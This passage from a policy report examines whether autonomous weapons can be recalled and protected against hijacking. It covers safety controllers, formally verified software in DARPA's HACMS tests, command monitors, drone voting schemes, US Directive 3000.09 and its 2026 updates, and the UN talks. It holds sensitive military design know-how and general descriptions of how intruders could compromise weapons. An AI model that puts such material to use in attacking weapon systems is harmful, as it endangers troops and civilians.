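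The benefit depends on the two computers failing independently. If the main software orders a wrong attack in one launch in 1,000, and the controller misses one such attack in 100, a wrong attack goes ahead once in 100,000 launches. But if both computers take their position from the same satellite receiver, one false signal can give both the wrong position, and the controller will then approve the wrong attack every time. A separate navigation sensor reduces this danger but adds weight, power consumption and cost. The controller will also sometimes block a correct attack.

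An attacker could target the controller's supplier or learn how to make the controller block everything. A simple controller helps because engineers can examine a small program thoroughly and rarely need to update it. They could store its code in memory that nobody can rewrite without opening the weapon, but they would then have to open every weapon to correct a mistake.

The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* describes a Navy idea for equipment on a missile that would detect whether it had gone off course during a test launch from a submarine. If it had, the equipment would destroy the missile without waiting for a person on the ground. An enemy would therefore have no radio destruct command to forge or jam. But a wrong position reading could make the equipment destroy a missile that was on course, and nobody could overrule it.

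### Formally verified software

A small controller is easier to secure because large programs always contain errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and the work took teams of engineers.

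Formal verification replaces some of this testing with proof. Engineers write an exact description of what a program should do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code behaves that way. Verifying all of a fighter's software takes too much work, but a small verified program can limit what the rest can do. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used one called seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code and divides a computer's software into separate compartments. The proofs guarantee that a program in one compartment cannot alter another's data unless the system's designers have allowed it.

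DARPA hired professional hackers to attack two aircraft before and after the change. They easily broke into the first, a hobby quadcopter, and compromised the second, the Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, within an hour. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had thought the Little Bird immune to cyberattack. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in 2013 the hackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they chose.

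Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, and Boeing's engineers did most of the equivalent work on the helicopter. The hackers had six weeks to break into the new version and failed. DARPA then gave them access to the helicopter's camera software, as if they had already found a flaw in it. They could not get out of the compartment that contained it, even though they had the source code and the design documents.

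In February 2017 the hackers attacked the helicopter in flight over Arizona. One attack came from an infected USB device and was meant to disable the camera. Another started in the camera software and was meant to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions a safety pilot who did not touch the controls, while DARPA describes two test pilots at the controls.

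This approach could make recall more reliable. Fisher reports in *Formal Methods at Scale* that researchers proved, among other properties, that the aircraft would act on any authenticated message it received. An intruder in the camera software therefore could not delete an instruction to stop. Such deletion is one of the main weaknesses of an ordinary software kill switch. The camera software also could not read the compartment that held the encryption keys.

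DARPA (2025) claimed that nobody had yet hacked the system, but the agency was describing its own programme, and the proofs have limits. The researchers assumed that attackers could not break the encryption, and they did not try to prevent jamming. They proved properties of particular components, but argued only informally from those proofs to the security of the whole aircraft. The helicopter's flight computer still ran an unverified operating system, though the verified software on the other computer stood between it and the outside world.

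The tests also covered safe flight but not target selection. Proving that the camera software cannot change the route does not show that a targeting program can tell a bus from a tank.

The programme produced a verified autopilot, but Amorim and colleagues report that it has not come into wide use, though DARPA says it has successfully applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. A later DARPA programme, PROVERS, is meant to make such tools usable by ordinary software developers, according to a presentation by Collins Aerospace (2024), a contractor. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that its team had finished an initial integration of seL4.

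### Weapons that can refuse orders

The HACMS aircraft would obey any order from an authorised user, including an order to crash. Cofer and colleagues defended this choice, arguing that engineers should not decide in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military aircraft. They accepted that if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity, there is no straightforward way to reduce the damage.

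Amorim and colleagues focus on attacks in which someone who controls the ground station, or an employee with a grudge, sends harmful orders that are correctly authenticated. According to its instructions, one common autopilot should not release a drone's parachute during a climb, but researchers found that it did. Another autopilot let users raise the limit on a drone's tilt speed from the default of 220 degrees per second to 1,800, but with certain other settings, a drone crashed at 221.

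The paper proposes a monitor that checks every command against safety rules before passing it to the flight software. The monitor and the network software run in separate seL4 compartments, so an intruder who breaks in through the radio cannot bypass the monitor. The design works with existing drone software, but the researchers ran it only on simulated drones.

A monitor on a weapon could block any order to attack coordinates close to a friendly base, just as soldiers would probably refuse it. This would give some protection against an attacker who has captured a control terminal. Neither encryption nor verified software can provide that protection by itself.

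Sometimes the order is genuine. Soldiers whose position has been overrun may call for fire on it, and they could die if the weapon refuses. An enemy who knows the rule could also shelter next to a protected site, or try to add false friendly positions to the weapon's list so that it refuses everything. A second officer with a separate key could be allowed to override a refusal. No such rule should apply to stop orders, because the monitor would then become another way for recall to fail.

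### Varied software and agreement among weapons

Running different software across a fleet makes it less likely that one flaw will compromise every weapon, but it does not reduce the average loss. Suppose each version has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that an enemy finds. With one version, the chance of losing the entire fleet is 10 per cent. With two independent versions, each on half the weapons, the chance of losing half the fleet is 18 per cent and the chance of losing all of it is 1 per cent. The average loss is 10 per cent of the fleet either way, but total loss is ten times less likely with two versions.

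The calculation assumes that the versions do not share a flaw, which is hard to guarantee if both teams used the same supplier's code. A military could limit the testing costs and unexpected interactions that Vignard warns about by varying the targeting software but keeping message formats and identification codes the same across the fleet. The case for using one version everywhere is stronger for the small verified core, since each new version would need its own proof.

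Weapons with different software can check each other's target identifications. Suppose three drones look at a vehicle, and two have to identify it as an enemy before any of them attacks. If each mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy 1 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, at least two will misidentify a friendly vehicle about once in 3,400 cases. If all three run the same software and it makes the same mistake on each, the vote will add no protection. Neural networks can be wrong even when their confidence scores are high. Scharre cites a study in which they identified patterns resembling static as animals or objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

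Voting works badly if an enemy hijacks one of the drones. If that drone always votes to attack, only one of the other two has to be mistaken for the group to attack wrongly, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. That is twice the error rate of a single uncompromised drone. Requiring all three to agree would reduce the error rate to one in 10,000, but the hijacked drone could then prevent every attack by voting against it. Voting also requires several drones close enough to see the same target, and links between them, which an enemy can jam. Each drone needs a safety controller to enforce the result, or the hijacked one could ignore the vote and attack alone.

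### Matching the design to the weapon

A short-range munition flies so briefly that limits fixed before launch can provide most of the protection. A reusable armed drone has more opportunities to do harm, which justifies the cost of a jam-resistant link and several independent safeguards.

Underwater systems are the hardest to supervise because ordinary radio signals barely penetrate seawater. Sound carries much further but travels at only about 1,500 metres per second, so an order from 30 kilometres away takes 20 seconds to arrive. The system could instead come near the surface once a week to renew its permission. Operators might then have to wait a week for it to stop, and each of the 26 visits in a six-month deployment could reveal its position.

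The table matches designs to these three cases. The matches are judgements based on the trade-offs above, not an established standard, and the intervals are only examples.

| Design choice | Short-range munition | Reusable armed drone | Long-deployed underwater system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command link | None for a flight of a few minutes; stop-only for a longer one | Two-way and jam-resistant, with a separate stop-only channel | Stop-only, by sound and on scheduled visits to the surface |
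| Keys on the weapon | None, or a public key only | Public key for orders; other keys replaced before each mission | Public key only, because an enemy may have months to find the weapon |
| Lost-link rule | Continue within the approved area, then self-destruct | Finish an approved attack, circle briefly, then return | Disarm and wait for recovery |
| Permission to attack | Lasts for the flight | Expires after five minutes | Expires after a week |
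| Limits before launch | Small area, little fuel, one warhead | Set area, few target types, no more missiles than the mission needs | Set patrol area away from friendly routes, few target types |
| Safety controller | Simple timer connected to the fuse | Separate computer with its own navigation sensor | Separate computer that can permanently disable the weapon |
| Software | Different versions across large batches | Verified core, with a monitor that can refuse attack orders | Verified core, because repairs at sea are so difficult |
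| Main remaining danger | Wrong or deceived targeting with no time to intervene | Prolonged jamming or a stolen operator identity | Slow recall and physical tampering |

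## What do military policy and international talks require?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so whether a weapon has any of these safeguards depends mainly on the policy of the military that buys it. The US Department of Defense issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require protection against hacking and limits on how long a weapon may attack. But neither requires every weapon to be recallable after launch, and neither addresses what designers should do if making a weapon recallable would also make it easier to hijack.

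The 2023 version was still in force in June 2026, when the White House ordered an update within 90 days. It was due by early September, so any of the requirements below may have changed.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside interference | Guard against "loss of control" to unauthorised parties | Guard against unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation" of the weapon |
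| Attack that does not go as intended | Stop or ask the operator if it takes too long | Stop or ask the operator if it goes beyond the intended time, area or other limits |
| Lost link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets | No specific rule |
| Supervised weapons that need no senior review | Those that defend crewed bases and vehicles from on the spot | Also those that operate away from people or defend uncrewed vehicles |
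| Waiver in an emergency | Three senior officials may request it | Any one of four senior officials may request it |

### Protection against hacking and tampering

A Department of Defense directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have "appropriate" cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms. Anti-tamper mechanisms make it harder for someone with physical access to a weapon to read or alter its contents, for example by copying a secret key from a captured drone. How much protection is appropriate depends on the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause, so a bomber needs more protection than a drone with a pistol. The directive refers designers to other military standards for the details and does not itself prescribe methods such as encryption or a separate key for each weapon.

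Testers have to attack the weapon's software repeatedly during development and check that the weapon can cope with an enemy who adapts. After the weapon enters service, the military has to watch for changes that require new tests of its resistance to interference. Engineers must also be able to reprogram it quickly if it starts to behave in unintended ways, but they have to test each change to make sure it does not weaken critical safety features. If an enemy has found a flaw, the need for speed conflicts with the need for testing, because the flaw stays open until testing ends. The directive sets no deadline for the reprogramming or the testing.

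The change from "loss of control" to "interfering" widened the policy to cover jamming and false satellite signals, but the policy became narrower about failures. The 2012 version called for weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements or hijacking. The 2023 version defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. This definition would not cover the loss of a drone that an enemy took over and landed intact, because there would have been no attack, though the separate requirement to guard against interference would.

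Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version. In *Noteworthy*, a set of notes on the new text, Scharre (2023) points out that the testing requirement was also softened. Tests once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, and now they have to provide "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more realistic, since testing cannot prove that a weapon has no flaws left. It also leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

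Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. It also found that the revision did not radically change the original policy.

### Ending an attack

Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must follow the rule to break off an attack or ask the operator if they cannot finish it as intended. Scharre concludes that the area limit, added in 2023, prevents the department from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. A weapon can follow this rule without a command link by using its own clock and position.

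However, the rule does not help if a weapon attacks the wrong target within the intended time and area, as a Harpy would if it attacked a captured radar inside its search area.

Other provisions deal with stopping a weapon. Its controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and must show them what state the weapon is in. The weapon's AI must also follow the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. None of these provisions mentions a radio link or states that deactivation must be possible in flight. A weapon might satisfy the ethical principle with an onboard monitor that detects a fault and disarms the warhead, but an intruder who controlled the software could switch off the monitor.

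The third provision, the definition of a supervised autonomous weapon, is stricter. Operators must be able to intervene and end an attack, even after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." In effect, this sets a time limit on recall that depends on how much damage the weapon can do. In the earlier example of 50 faulty drones, a stop order that took effect after 40 minutes would have prevented nothing, so a fleet that took that long to stop could hardly qualify as supervised.

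But the department also permits autonomous weapons that nobody can stop after launch, if senior officials approve them. Semi-autonomous weapons do not have to be recallable either. The directive counts fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that make it likely that the only targets in the seeker's view are ones a person chose.

### The missing rule on lost links

In 2012 the Department of Defense had an explicit rule for weapons that lose contact, but it covered only semi-autonomous weapons carried by or built into uncrewed vehicles. Designers had to make sure that such a weapon would not select and attack new targets by itself if communications failed or deteriorated. The weapon could still finish an attack on a target that an authorised person had already chosen, so the rule would have allowed last-mile autonomy.

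The rule is missing from the 2023 version. Scharre's notes cover only the most significant changes and do not include the removal, which may have mattered less than it seems. For example, a drone might need a person to approve each target but choose its own when the enemy jams its link. Under the 2012 version, this drone would have broken the rule for semi-autonomous weapons and needed approval from senior officials, who could have granted it. Under the 2023 version, it would generally still need senior approval, which officials could also grant, because it has an autonomous mode.

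The removal matters more when the behaviour is unintended. A software error like the one that sent the Fire Scout towards Washington in 2010 could make a semi-autonomous weapon start choosing its own targets. The 2012 rule required designers to prevent this. The 2023 version treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if its makers *intend* it to attack only targets an operator has chosen, and relies on general requirements for testing and robustness to catch such errors.

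Another change makes the communications link more important. Under the 2012 version, a supervised autonomous weapon could skip the senior review only if it was located at the crewed base or vehicle it defended. As Scharre explains, this gave people physical control, so they could shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023, a weapon can also skip the review if it defends a base remotely over a network or protects an uncrewed ship that carries it. Operators may then be able to stop the weapon only by remote command, which an enemy may be able to jam.

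The exemption covers weapons that attack objects such as missiles, aircraft and vehicles, not people. This limits the harm to civilians on the ground but doesn't protect people inside the aircraft and vehicles. The Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 both had crews.

### Reviews, waivers and exclusions

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The officials must check, among other things, its cybersecurity, its limits on time and area, and its risk to anything that is not a target. A modified weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

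The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre calls this an escape clause from the approval process, and notes that the officials no longer need to agree before asking for a waiver. The basic requirements for cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms, which are in a different part of the directive, still apply under a waiver. But the officials no longer check that designers have met them, at a time when the designers are probably in a hurry.

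The directive excludes mines, although they can remain deployed for months and recall is most valuable on long deployments. It could cover an armed underwater vehicle that waits near a coast, but not if the military classes the vehicle as a mine.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the American military and intelligence agencies, ordered the update to the directive. It also requires the defence secretary to review the directive every year. The update must respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's policy, whose main aim is faster adoption of AI.

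Two of that policy's requirements affect recall. The first is that AI systems be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed." This is broader than the 2023 directive's requirement for clear procedures to deactivate a weapon. Operators cannot monitor or correct a weapon in flight without a communications link, so a strict reading would rule out the Harpy and most fire-and-forget missiles. Under a looser reading, the military could comply by monitoring the results of each launch and correcting the weapons still in storage.

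The second demand is that no company or adversary be able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. No weapon with a radio link can fully meet this standard, because jamming is always possible. A remote stop command makes the standard even harder to meet, because an enemy might misuse the command, as Strategic Air Command feared with its nuclear missiles.

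The first demand favours keeping a command link, but the second favours removing it. The memorandum states both in the same paragraph and does not rank them.

The demand is easier to apply to suppliers. A contract can forbid a company from switching off its software or changing it in an unannounced update, and the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policy. It is less clear whether this protects a weapon that relies on a commercial satellite service such as Starlink. The memorandum counts networking as part of the technology behind AI, but its ban on outside interference refers only to AI systems.

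### Human monitoring in the April 2026 doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how the American military chooses targets, but did not make it public. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. The doctrine says that people currently initiate actions, and describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

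Asked about the report, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement does not strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future. But the statement goes further than the 2023 directive, which requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how to approve weapons that select their own targets.

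The difference between initiating and monitoring an attack matters most when the link fails. Jamming prevents an attack that a person has to start, but an attack that AI has started may continue unmonitored, depending on the weapon's lost-link rule. The department dropped its only explicit requirement for such a rule in 2023. None of the passages that Bloomberg quoted covers what should happen when the person monitoring loses contact.

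The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Anthropic, whose AI the Pentagon used in operations against Iran, had already fallen out with the department over human oversight. The company insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

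### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

At the convention's review conference in December 2021, the United States, Russia, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing talks on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which got little support. Forty countries, including China, had called for new law by then, but China wanted to ban only the use of autonomous weapons, which would leave countries free to develop them.

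Support has since grown. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three (Russia, Belarus and North Korea), with 15 abstentions. The resolution led to a meeting in New York in May 2025, and Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reported that more than 120 countries then supported negotiating a treaty. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. These figures measure somewhat different things, and voting for a resolution commits a country to much less than signing a treaty.

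The next CCW review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. According to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Their proposal did not succeed. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose a weaker verb, which press reports give as "develop" or "elaborate".

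Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down".

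The mandate goes further than the one from 2021, which gave governments ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider "possible measures", because they have now agreed to produce a text. But the consensus rule still applies, so the countries that opposed binding rules in November can also block them in 2028. Human Rights Watch suggested in 2021 that supporters could negotiate a treaty on their own, as happened with antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not bind countries that refused to join, which would probably include some of the main developers of autonomous weapons.

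The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed to start treaty negotiations immediately. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricts the development and use of all others. A ban on targeting people would limit what a weapon's own software could do, whether or not the weapon had a communications link, but it would not stop a hijacker from steering the weapon into a crowd.

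The effect of a ban on unpredictable weapons would depend on how it defined "unpredictable". Nobody can predict what a weapon will do after an enemy has altered its software, so a very broad definition could cover almost any weapon that contains a computer. A definition limited to weapons whose effects users cannot foresee in normal operation would leave hacking to other rules.

Human Rights Watch wants all remaining autonomous weapons to operate only under "meaningful human control". That phrase could mean that a person must be able to intervene until the last moment, which would require a link and make jamming a legal problem as well as a military one. It could also mean that a person must make well-informed decisions before launch, in which case a weapon with no link might comply.

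### When recall and security conflict

Suppose the American military has to choose between two versions of a munition that searches for enemy radars for two hours. The first has no command link and destroys itself when the time is up. The second has a link that lets operators stop or retarget it, but testers find that an intruder at the operators' terminal could do the same.

Under the 2023 directive, either version could win approval. The first complies with the limits on time and area and has no link for an enemy to attack, but nobody could stop it if friendly troops captured a radar. The second fits the ethical principle on deactivation better, but reviewers might find its cybersecurity inadequate. They would have to judge which version reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The directive has no guidance on how to weigh a wrong attack that nobody can stop against a hijack, so two competent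 panels could reach opposite decisions. A third version that accepted only a stop command would ease this trade-off, but the directive does not require anyone to consider it.

There is a good argument for leaving this to case-by-case review, because the right answer depends on the weapon and reviewers can examine each one. If every weapon had to be recallable, even munitions that fly for only a few minutes would need a link. A rule that every link must be secure against any attacker would rule out links altogether, including on weapons that stay out for months.

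The weakness of this approach is that outsiders cannot tell how the reviewers decide. The directive does not require them to publish their reasons. It also does not require them to record whether operators can recall a weapon, how late in its flight a stop order still works, or what the weapon does when its link fails. An ally would need those facts to protect its troops when they operate near the weapon.
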